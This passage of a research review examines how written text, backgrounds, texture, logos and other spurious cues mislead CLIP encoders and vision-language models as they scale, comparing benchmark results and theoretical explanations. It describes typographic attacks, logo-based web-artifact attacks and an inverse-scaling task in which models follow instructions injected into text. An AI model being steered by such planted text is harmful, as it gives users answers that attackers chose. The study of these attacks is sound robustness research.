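| Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | undisclosed | 90.9 | 70.9 | 23.4 |

Total size makes no clear difference within Qwen3.5, where the model with 397 billion parameters is misled about as often as the one with 9 billion. The rate does fall slightly as active parameters increase, by about 3 points from the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the largest and by 8 points between the two Gemma models. Both differences are small compared with the gap between Gemini and all the other models. Being proprietary doesn't fully explain that gap, since ByteDance's proprietary Seed 2.1 Pro changed 46.8% of its answers, about as many as the open models.

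*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui et al., 2026) found a stronger relation with size in the previous Qwen generation. On videos with contradictory text, Qwen3-VL with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters scored 27.8%, 27.6% and 50.2% on the first of three datasets, 28.4%, 34.7% and 42.6% on the second, and 12.1%, 15.7% and 26.7% on the third. Guessing would score 25%. These figures are accuracies rather than drops in accuracy, so the larger models may have done better partly because they understood the videos better to begin with. Gemini 3.1 Pro again scored much higher, at 60% to 73%.

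Comparing these results with GPT-4o's 96.8% on SCAM doesn't show that models have become easier to mislead, because the false text differs. A caption saying that someone succeeded at a task when they failed is more plausible than a note saying "taxi" beside a clock, and checking it may require following the whole video. In VisualTrust, false captions about whether or how an event happened changed 72% of correct answers, while those about what a thing or place is, the closest match to SCAM, changed 29%.

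Zhu and colleagues also read 600 reasoning traces that three models produced before answering. Depending on the model, 75% to 100% of traces cited the caption as evidence when the answer had switched, compared with 4% to 5% when it had stayed correct. Some of the traces with switched answers mentioned that the video contradicted the caption, but 86% of those explained the contradiction away, for example by reinterpreting what an object was or the order of events. Such traces may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but they show that a model can register the conflicting evidence and still give the caption's answer.

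## Which other misleading cues weaken as models grow?

Larger models rely less on texture, and unusual backgrounds reduce their accuracy less. Some other cues don't weaken as clearly. A second object in the picture, or a person's gender when the question is about hair colour, can mislead a large encoder about as badly as a small one. Text is therefore not the only misleading cue that can persist as models grow.

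### Unusual backgrounds

An encoder may use snow as evidence for a polar bear. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set, CounterAnimal, to measure this reliance. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a ViT-B/32 encoder trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The encoder recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

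The table shows the background gap, which is accuracy on the easy group minus accuracy on the hard group, in percentage points. The candidate labels are all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DFN is a dataset that a trained filtering network selected from the web.

| Training data | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 | bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 30.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 | – | – | – |
| LAION-2B | 24.2 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
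| OpenAI | 23.5 | 16.5 | 15.1 | – | – | – |
| DataComp | 22.2 | 16.1 | 9.4 | – | – | – |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs | – | 14.4 | 10.2 | – | – | – |

The gap shrinks as models grow for every training dataset, with one small reversal at ViT-g/14. More data of the same kind helps much less. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it narrows the gap by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Even these figures may overstate the benefit, because an encoder trained on LAION-400M selected the photographs, which probably makes other encoders trained on the same data look worse. Wang and colleagues leave LAION-400M and ViT-B/32 out of their scaling comparisons for this reason. Careful data selection helps more than added data. DataComp is smaller than LAION-2B, but the ViT-L/14 trained on it has a much smaller gap.

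Part of the improvement with size comes from better recognition of animals. The LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16 gets 26.8% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.8% of the hard ones, or 1.7 times as many. bigG gets 12.4% and 23.0% wrong, or 1.9 times as many. Both error rates roughly halved, and so did the gap between them, but an unusual background still nearly doubles the risk of an error. Wang and colleagues corrected for this differently, by fitting a line that predicts accuracy on the hard group from accuracy on the easy one, and report that larger encoders still do better than smaller ones.

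Image classifiers trained on ImageNet without captions have smaller gaps than most CLIP encoders. Their gaps also tend to shrink as the models grow, from 18.3 points for ResNet-18 to 13.6 for ResNet-101, although ViT-L/16 does slightly worse than ViT-B/16. The comparison isn't quite fair to CLIP, since the test contains only backgrounds that had misled a CLIP encoder.

### How much of the gap comes from the background?

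The photographs in the hard group may also be harder for other reasons, such as the animal's pose or its distance from the camera. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by replacing everything around the animal with grey and cropping the picture to the animal. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it has causes other than the background. Some of the 6.5-point drop may also be due to cropping, which makes the animal larger.

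Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to the background. They divided each picture into regions of similar patches, stopped the class token from attending to one region at a time, and measured how much the picture's match with the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay mainly outside the object. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, 6.2% of errors in CounterAnimal's easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may undercount background-driven errors, since a background could lead the model to pick the wrong one of two similar animals without being the most important part of the picture.

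Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 different backgrounds. They also varied the object's size and viewpoint, among other things. The table includes encoders trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-2B. The last two columns estimate how often the background caused an error, by multiplying each encoder's error rate by the share of its errors that were background-driven.

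| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven errors, % of all pictures | The same, with smaller objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, B/32 | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 29.8 |
| OpenAI, B/16 | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| OpenAI, L/14 | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| LAION-2B, L/14 | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B, H/14 | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 23.3 |
| LAION-2B, bigG/14 | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 21.7 |

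With objects at their normal size, the background caused errors in about 7% of pictures regardless of encoder size. The larger encoders were more accurate because they made fewer errors of other kinds. When the object was smaller, background-driven errors were much more common, but they fell as encoder size increased. Increasing encoder size may therefore reduce reliance on the background mainly when the object is hard to make out. The edited pictures could contain artefacts that affect these results, but the results are still a good reason not to attribute all of the shrinking gap on CounterAnimal to declining reliance on backgrounds.

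### Texture and shape

The standard test of texture uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) describes how 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures produced the 1,280 test images. The usual score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

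Here *N* counts the answers that match the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither don't affect the score.

People choose the shape 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does so 22% of the time, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports 26% for the ResNet-50 it tested, 29% for the smallest version of the vision transformer DeiT (about 5 million parameters), 38% for a version with 22 million, and 55% for a ViT-L with 304 million. The largest model tested in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reached 87%, then the highest score on record for a vision model.

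Size may not be the only cause of that large change, because the 22-billion-parameter model also trained on about 4 billion images, far more than ImageNet contains. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* found no overall relationship between shape bias and parameter count among the smaller models. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reports that ResNets trained on a private set of 300 million images didn't rank in order of size on this test either.

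The effect of data is just as hard to isolate. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP training raised shape bias by 7% in one architecture and 12% in another, compared with supervised training. But CLIP training changes both the learning task and the data.

A model's shape bias can also rise without the model getting better at recognising shapes. If 40 answers match the shape and 40 match the texture, the score is 50%. If the model then gets worse at recognising textures and only 20 answers match them, the score rises to 67%. *FlexiViT* (2022) found that larger patches raised shape bias mainly by lowering texture accuracy.

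### Extra objects and gender

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 encoders on two image sets with known spurious cues. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blonde hair, and gender is the cue because few blonde people in the set are men. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the cues are the city or country background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is accuracy on the worst-classified group, which in CelebA is often blonde men.

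Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between encoders that differed in size but had the same family, training data, resolution and patch size. The last two columns show how the larger encoder did in these comparisons.

| Test | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with dataset size | Average change (points) | Larger encoder better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 | 25 of 26 |
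| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 | 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 | 12 of 26 |

Larger encoders were almost always better at ordinary recognition, but no more reliable when a cue was misleading. The results don't establish that size makes them less reliable, because the UrbanCars scores don't change steadily with size. From ViT-L/14 to bigG, the four LAION-2B encoders score 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. A low worst-group score also doesn't always mean that an encoder relies on the background or the second object, because an encoder that favours one type of car in every scene scores low too.

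The candidate phrases also seem to matter a great deal. Rubinstein and colleagues report a worst-group score of 87.2% for a CLIP ViT-L/14 on UrbanCars, whereas encoders trained on OpenAI's data average 48.7% in the larger survey. When Sarridis and colleagues switched to a set of 80 phrasings, the correlation with parameter count rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

UrbanCars also tests two cues, the background and a second object, on the same encoders. When only the background conflicted with the car, the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.49, almost as high as when nothing conflicted (0.52). When only the second object conflicted, the correlation was 0.25. Size therefore seems to help more with a misleading background than with a misleading object, which fits the results from CounterAnimal.

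Dataset size looks more useful than parameter count in the table, but much of its apparent benefit may come from including encoders trained on very little data. The average UrbanCars score rises from 21.2% for encoders trained on 13 million pairs from CommonPool to 62.0% for about a billion pairs, then levels off at 60.8% for 12.8 billion. Encoders trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B average 60.3% and 62.2%. These averages mix different architectures, but they suggest, as CounterAnimal does, that adding more of the same data stops helping once there is plenty of it.

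Smaller patches tend to make encoders more vulnerable to written words, but they had the opposite effect on UrbanCars. In seven matched pairs, encoders with 16-pixel patches scored 6.8 points higher on average than those with 32-pixel patches.

### Watermarks and logos

Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how an image classifier learned to use the watermark as evidence for "carton". *SLANT* (2024) cites earlier work that found the same reliance on the watermark in models from ResNet-50 to CLIP. A model can use the watermark this way without reading it, just by recognising a pattern that often appears with cartons.

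In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched a web dataset for other patterns of this kind. They pasted logos, symbols and pieces of text onto pictures and kept those that most often produced a chosen wrong label, excluding any text that spelled out the label. Brown logos could make a model answer "brown hair", and red-and-white designs could make it answer "Japan". Graphics without text also worked, but less well than text or graphics containing text.

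The logo attacks succeeded against ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Logos can therefore still mislead the larger encoders, but these results don't show whether reliance on logos increases, decreases or stays the same as models grow.

### Text and other cues on the same models

A background gap and a typographic drop measure different things, so a gap of 10 points and a drop of 30 don't mean that text is three times as misleading. CounterAnimal compares different photographs taken in the wild, and an unusual background doesn't necessarily suggest a particular wrong answer. A typographic attack adds the name of a wrong answer to a scene, and in SCAM that answer is one of only two options.

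Comparing the directions of change is safer. From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, the DataComp encoders' background gap narrows by 13 points while their accuracy on SCAM falls by 19, so they rely less on backgrounds but are more easily misled by text. From ViT-H/14 to bigG, however, the LAION-2B encoders improve on both tests.

Few studies measure several misleading cues on the same models, and most of those, including one by Sarridis and colleagues, leave out text in images. Dreyer and colleagues included it. They built a test from more than 220 of the mistaken matches they had found by analyzing CLIP's features, some of them due to written text, and added 50 spurious cues already known from ImageNet. They measured how often a real picture of the class scored higher than one of these distractors.

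Larger encoders consistently did better on this test. Text remained a weak point for matching pictures to phrases, which handled text worse than a linear classifier did but handled spurious visual cues better. The study therefore provides no evidence that text becomes more misleading as encoders grow while other cues become less so.

This doesn't contradict the results on SCAM, because Dreyer and colleagues compared two pictures against one phrase, whereas SCAM compares two phrases against one picture. An encoder passes the first test if a picture of a real dog matches "dog" better than a picture with the word "dog" on it does. It could get better at this while the written word gains influence on SCAM.

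## Why would scale strengthen one cue and weaken another?

The most promising explanation is that an encoder learns to weight each cue by how much it helps predict the caption. Almost any encoder can detect snow, but snow becomes less useful once the encoder can recognise the animal in it. A written word is useful only to an encoder that can read, and it often helps predict parts of the caption that the object doesn't. This explanation fits most of the results for contrastive encoders, though not SigLIP's robustness. For LVLMs, a theory from research on language models fits better, but it is too vague to test properly.

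### What the loss rewards

The score that minimises CLIP's loss follows from an argument that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals made in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). They used a similar loss to predict later parts of a signal, such as speech, from earlier parts, but the argument also applies to pictures and captions.

Suppose that a picture *x* comes with *N* captions. One is its true partner, and the rest are random draws from the dataset. Without the picture, every caption is equally likely to be the partner. With it, Bayes' rule gives caption *j* the probability

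$$\frac{p(c_j \mid x)\,/\,p(c_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(c_k \mid x)\,/\,p(c_k)}$$

Here *p*(*c*) is how common the caption is overall, and *p*(*c* | *x*) is how likely it is to accompany this picture. The loss is lowest when CLIP's softmax gives exactly these probabilities, so the exponential of the score must be proportional to the ratio. In the notation of CLIP's loss, with *u* for the picture's vector, *v* for the caption's vector and *s* for the logit scale, the best score is

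$$s\,u\cdot v = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c) + \text{constant}$$

The number of captions, *N*, drops out. If CLIP only matched pictures to captions, the constant could differ between pictures, because adding the same amount to all of one picture's caption scores doesn't change its softmax. But CLIP also matches captions to pictures, so the constant must be the same for all pairs.

The second term matters because it keeps a caption from scoring well just for being common. The caption "photo" suits almost any picture, so seeing a particular picture hardly raises the caption's probability. But a picture of a taxi might raise the probability of a caption about taxis by a factor of ten thousand.

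Real encoders only approximate this optimum, because their vectors have a limited number of dimensions and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, warn against using this type of loss to measure how much information two things share. But their results suggest that contrastive learning benefits from learning the ratios themselves, and the argument here depends only on the ratios.

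### Adding up the evidence

Take the clock with the note that reads "taxi". Let *o* be what the encoder extracts from the object and *w* what it extracts from the writing. If *o* and *w* are independent once the caption is known, their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. The difference between the two scores is then

$$s\,\Delta = \log\frac{p(o \mid \text{taxi})}{p(o \mid \text{clock})} + \log\frac{p(w \mid \text{taxi})}{p(w \mid \text{clock})}$$

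The first term is negative because the object looks like a clock. The second is positive if the encoder can read the note. The label depends on which term is larger in magnitude. If the second grows faster than the first, an encoder can become easier to mislead even as it gets better at recognising clocks.

These logarithms are in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The total for the clock photograph in SCAM is 1.95 nats in favour of "taxi".

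Treating the two cues as independent is only an approximation. Among pictures captioned "ketchup", those that show a bottle are more likely to contain the written word than those that show a plate of chips. The bottle and the word then overlap as evidence, so adding their weights counts some of it twice.

### How much a word weighs

An invented example shows how quickly reading can increase the weight of a word. Assume that a word in the caption also appears in the picture 15% of the time, close to the average for LAION-2B. If the caption doesn't contain the word, assume that it appears in 1 picture in 100,000. An encoder detects the word in a fraction *h* of the pictures that contain it, and wrongly detects it in a fraction *f* of those that don't. When the encoder detects the word, its weight is

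$$\log\frac{0.15\,h + 0.85\,f}{0.00001\,h + 0.99999\,f}$$

All the rates in the table are assumptions, not measurements.

| Encoder | Words detected, *h* | False detections, *f* | Weight of the word (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader | 20% | 1% | 1.35 |
| Detects more words | 95% | 1% | 2.71 |
| Makes fewer false detections | 20% | 0.01% | 5.69 |
| Strong reader | 95% | 0.01% | 7.17 |
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 9.62 |

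Now suppose the object provides 5 nats of evidence for "clock". When the weak reader detects "taxi" on the note, it still gives "taxi" a probability of only 2.5%, while the strong reader gives it 90%. The strong reader also detects the note in nearly every picture, whereas the weak one misses it four times out of five.

Most of the increase comes from fewer false detections. An encoder that often confuses "taxi" with "text" can't give much weight to either word, however often it detects writing. Reading tests that report only the share of words correctly identified may therefore miss much of what determines a word's influence.

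The text's influence also depends on the captions. If only 1.5% of caption words appeared in their pictures, the strong reader's weight on the text would fall from 7.17 to 4.88 nats, and the clock would narrowly outweigh it. Because the weight is a logarithm, removing even nine-tenths of the repeated words would leave the text with considerable influence.

The formula also predicts that rare words weigh more than common ones, since a rare word is less likely to appear by chance. When Lin and colleagues compared pictures of single words with the same words as typed text, both OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and the version trained on LAION-2B gave slightly higher similarities to rarer words. But longer words also scored higher, and rare words tend to be long, so rarity may not be the cause.

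### Why the background matters less

In a second invented example, polar bears and brown bears are equally common, and captions always name the right one. Snow is in the background for 90% of the polar bears and 10% of the brown bears. Small and large encoders detect snow equally well because it is so easy to detect. At either size, seeing snow therefore adds log 9, or 2.2 nats, in favour of "polar bear".

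An encoder that can tell the bears apart by appearance 70% of the time gets only 0.85 nats of evidence from the animal. If it sees a brown bear on snow, the background outweighs that evidence, and "polar bear" gets a probability of 79% even when the animal looks brown to the encoder. An encoder that is right 99% of the time gets 4.6 nats from the animal, which is enough to outweigh the same snow and lower the probability of "polar bear" to 8%.

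Training also does less to preserve the background cue when the encoder is stronger. Using the snow lowers the average loss by 0.32 nats per picture for the weaker encoder, but by less than 0.02 for the stronger one. If the encoder could always identify the bear, the snow would not lower the loss at all, because it helps predict the caption only by helping to identify the animal.

Written text often distinguishes an image from others that show the same kind of object. If 1 picture in 1,000 shows a mug, a training batch of 32,768 contains about 33 mugs, and only the slogan printed on a mug may show which picture belongs with the caption "Best Sheep Trainer Alive". Better object recognition doesn't make this information redundant, so training keeps rewarding better reading.

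The same reasoning might explain why larger encoders improved more on UrbanCars images with a misleading background than on those with a misleading second object. A caption may well mention a cow beside a car, so the cow can help predict the caption even when the encoder has already recognised the car. However, the phrases in that test describe only the car, so this explanation applies only loosely.

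### Easy cues and predictive cues

Shortcut learning is the reliance on spurious cues. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right label in training, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it.

The experiments used artificial datasets with two classes and two cues. The more predictive cue gave the right class 90% of the time. Multiplying the other cue's values made it more available, meaning that it had a larger effect on the input. Comparing each trained network with the statistically best classifier showed whether the network relied on the available cue more than its predictivity justified.

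When both cues were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one, and if the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. With the data held fixed, this bias toward the more available cue was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer, but linear models were relatively free of it.

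Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Write *a* for the factor that multiplies a cue, and μ for the distance between each class's average and the boundary between the classes, a number that rises with predictivity. Under several simplifying assumptions, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the better cue when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{better}}\,\mu_{\text{better}}$$

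μ is 1.04 for a cue that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time, so a shortcut would need to be only about 24% larger than the better cue to have more influence. Hermann and colleagues used much larger ratios in the experiments, such as 64, so the formula is more useful for showing the trade-off than for predicting when the shortcut will have more influence.

In pictures, an object's size affects how available its cues are. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape as a cue. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Making the bird larger or removing parts of the background or the background's colour helped the networks when the background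 was misleading.

By these definitions, a background is a typical shortcut because it is large, easy to detect and only moderately predictive. A written word is usually small, and the encoder has to combine strokes into letters and letters into a word to read it. But once the encoder can read the word, it may be the most predictive thing in the picture if the caption repeats it. In training, text is therefore less like a shortcut and more like the cue that Hermann and colleagues consider the right one to use.

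Availability and predictivity can also influence each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available, by the paper's measure, when its correlation with the right label increased. Parrot captions may therefore both reward reading and make words easier for the network to learn.

### Cues that take ability to exploit

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a small network. The true label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input predicts it alone. A separate spurious cue predicts the label directly, though less reliably. The network learns the spurious cue first, and then fails to learn the true rule from a number of examples that would normally be enough.

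If CLIP learns in a similar order, it should use colours and backgrounds early in training and written words late. That would explain why text starts to mislead encoders only after much training. But in the proof the misleading cue is the simple one, whereas typographic attacks exploit written text, which is a complicated cue.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, distinguishes superficial spurious cues, such as the number of times a symbol appears, from structural spurious cues, such as the shape of the graph that connects the statements. A model can read the superficial cues almost directly from its input, but it has to compute the structural ones. A snowy background is closer to a superficial cue, while a written word is closer to a structural one.

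*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a stronger model exploiting a cue more fully than a weaker one. The models had to detect fake news, but the articles' style revealed their publisher, and the publisher predicted whether they were true. A pretrained transformer learned this cue more precisely than a simple linear model and ranked the test articles almost perfectly. When the cue stopped working, the transformer's average precision, a measure of ranking quality, fell 2.5 times as much as the linear model's.

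The study's explanation is that the dataset had no true and false articles from the same publisher, so a model could not learn from it to separate truth from style. Web captions are less extreme, since hundreds of millions of pictures in LAION-2B contain writing that shares no word with the caption. An encoder can learn from these that writing is sometimes irrelevant. But its training data probably includes far fewer pictures like those in an attack, where a legible label names one ordinary object and the caption names another.

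### Do larger models memorise the exceptions?

Some theory predicts that larger models should rely more on spurious cues of every kind. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CelebA's hair-colour task, where blonde men are the exceptions. They gave rare combinations of hair colour and gender extra weight in training so that each group counted equally.

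The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fit all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how much a model has to memorise. A small model can't memorise the blonde men, so it has to find a rule that works for them too. A large one can use gender to predict hair colour in most pictures and memorise the exceptions. In simulations, large models did this only when the exceptions were rare enough and the spurious cue was clear enough compared with the real one. When the groups were balanced, larger models did better.

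Part of this may carry over to text. In the simulations, the data alone determine how clear the spurious cue is, but the clarity of a written word also depends on how well the encoder reads. Better reading could therefore make a model rely more on text even if the captions stay the same.

Memorisation is a poor explanation for typographic attacks. The ViT-L/14 trained on unfiltered CommonPool processed about 13 billion samples from a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, so most pairs appeared about once. Its image encoder has some 300 million parameters, too few to memorise billions of exceptions, yet text lowers its accuracy by 25 points. CLIP's training also doesn't give rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained without such weighting had poor worst-group results at every size, so their theory gives no reason to expect a trend with size in CLIP.

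Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reach a more favourable conclusion about scale. They start with linear regression on inputs that combine an object with a background, where the label depends only on the object. With enough data and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), regression finds the true weights, and the background's weight is close to zero. Regularisation shrinks the object's weights, and the correlated background makes up for some of the loss.

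They then prove that a simple nonlinear model with far more parameters than training examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of values that describe the object (the background has the same number), *n* is the number of training examples, *p* is the number of parameters and λ is the explicit penalty. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the network's activation function. Even when λ is zero, the model acts as if it had a penalty, which shrinks as the data grows. Once this penalty is small, reducing it further also reduces reliance on the background.

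This result assumes that the background reveals nothing about the label once the object is known. Parrot captions break that assumption for text because they repeat words written in the image. The true weight of text in the training data is then above zero, and a regression with more data would move towards that weight instead of towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli don't consider this case, but it follows from the same reasoning and offers a simple explanation of how more training could weaken the background cue and strengthen the text cue.

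The measured background gaps only partly fit the theory. They shrink as models grow, but adding data of the same kind barely reduces them, even though data matters more than model size in the theory's formula. CLIP also differs greatly from the theory's network, which has fixed random features and learns only its last layer.

### Distractor tasks

Another precedent comes from language models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes.

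McKenzie and colleagues attribute the results on four of the winning tasks to a distractor task, an easier task that a model can do instead of the intended one. In one example, the model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models can't handle the format and answer almost at random. Larger ones associate "beagle" with "dog" but miss the "not", so they choose "dog" and do worse than chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that still larger models should learn to take account of the "not" and recover.

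In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked for that recovery in PaLM, a Google language model with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as the largest models in the contest. As the model grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four, and improved steadily on one. On several of the six, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative, and they didn't test it.

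When an LVLM is asked to name a clock with a note on it that says "taxi", the real task is naming the object, and reading the note is a distractor task. A small model that couldn't read would ignore the note. A larger one would read it and answer "taxi", and a still larger one would correctly interpret the question as being about the object. Gemma 3's scores on SCAM roughly follow this pattern, except that even the smallest model can already read.

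If the models misunderstood which task to do, a clearer instruction should help. A single worked example changed all four of PaLM's falling trends to flat or U-shaped ones. Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt telling LVLMs not to get fooled by typographic attacks, and it made almost no difference. A warning gives less guidance than a worked example, so this is only weak evidence against the distractor explanation.

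In another task from the contest, models had to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, but the last sentence contained a new instruction. Performance first improved with scale, as models learned to capitalise, then got worse as they began to follow the new instruction. Contrastive encoders trained on unfiltered CommonPool show the same pattern on attacked photographs.

### Predictions and observations

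The table compares four explanations with the main findings. "Opposite" means the explanation predicts the reverse of what researchers found. The memorisation column generously assumes that the theory extends to models trained like CLIP.

| Observation | Weighing evidence | Simple cues first | Memorising exceptions | Distractor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders with the least training show no typographic drop | Predicted | Predicted | Opposite | Predicted |
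| The drop usually grows with samples seen | Predicted if reading improves faster than recognition | Predicted | Opposite | Predicted, up to a point |
| Parrot captions increase the influence of text | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | No prediction |
| ViT-bigG/14 is harder to mislead than ViT-H/14 | Possible | No prediction | Opposite | No prediction |
| SigLIP reads well but has a small drop | Only if its data differ | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
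| Gemma 3 gets worse, then better | No prediction | No prediction | Opposite for the largest model | Predicted |
| Background gaps shrink with size | Predicted | Opposite for deeper networks | Opposite | No prediction |

The encoders that show no drop on SCAM are the least trained, not the ones with the fewest parameters. It is hard to tell how well they read, because Lin and colleagues' word-similarity score is a poor measure of reading. On that score, the encoder trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs gets 0.268 and the one trained on 1.28 billion gets 0.338. Only the second shows a drop, which fits the idea that reading comes first, but that encoder also has smaller patches.

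The evidence for parrot captions is also indirect, because neither Lin and colleagues nor Westerhoff and colleagues varied the share of such captions and then measured the drop.

The evidence-weighing explanation is consistent with bigG's recovery because the weight of a word has an upper limit. In the invented example, even perfect reading can't raise it above 9.6 nats, and a model that already detects most words gains little from detecting more. If false detections stayed the same, bigG's lead over ViT-H/14 in word recognition would add only about 0.16 nats, which a slightly clearer view of the object would cancel. This doesn't explain why the recovery comes at bigG's size, and the explanation would have fit equally well if bigG had been easier to mislead.

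A distractor task can't easily explain the same recovery in a contrastive encoder. The encoder receives no question that identifies the real task, and its loss rewards a match with the caption whether the match comes from the object or the writing.

### What none of them explains

SigLIP is the most important exception. In a batch of *N* pairs, its yes-or-no loss compares each picture with one true caption and *N* − 1 false ones, so the best score is the same as CLIP's apart from a constant:

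$$\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c) - \log(N-1)$$

The constant doesn't affect which caption scores highest, so SigLIP and CLIP should be equally easy to mislead if trained perfectly on the same data. SigLIP's robustness must come from its private training data, differences in how the two losses behave before training reaches the optimum, or something else in its training. Having far fewer parrot captions in its data would explain the robustness, but SigLIP also reads better than CLIP at the same resolution.

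The vulnerability of OpenAI's encoders is almost as hard to explain. More parrot captions in OpenAI's private data could increase the weight of text, but in the invented example, doubling their share would add only about 0.7 nats. Even if every caption word appeared in its picture, the weight would rise by only 1.9 nats. That might be enough to change many labels if the object's lead was usually narrow, but nobody has shown that it was.

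The mixed effect of higher resolution is also puzzling. Sharper images strengthen the evidence from both the word and the object, so the idea that models weigh evidence doesn't predict whether the drop will be larger or smaller.

The distractor explanation is similarly weak for LVLMs because it doesn't specify how large a model must be before it recovers. False captions on videos misled small and large Qwen3.5 models about equally often. The large ones may still be too small to recover on this task, or models may never recover on it at any size. The explanation fits both possibilities. It also doesn't explain why the mid-sized Gemma model does worse than the smallest one when both can read.

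## Can a model keep reading without being misled?

A model can largely keep reading without being misled if some part of the system takes the task into account. Fine-tuning an encoder or switching off some of its attention heads reduces the influence of written words in every picture, including those where the words are useful. Other remedies, which change the candidate phrases, the question or the way the system checks its answer, leave the model able to read when a task requires it.

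### Is the model wrong to trust the label?

One could object that the model isn't making a mistake. Most labels are true, and *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* points out that text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names. The phrase "a photo of a dog" could also mean either the animal or the word. If a picture shows a cat with "dog" written on it, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" both describe something in the picture.

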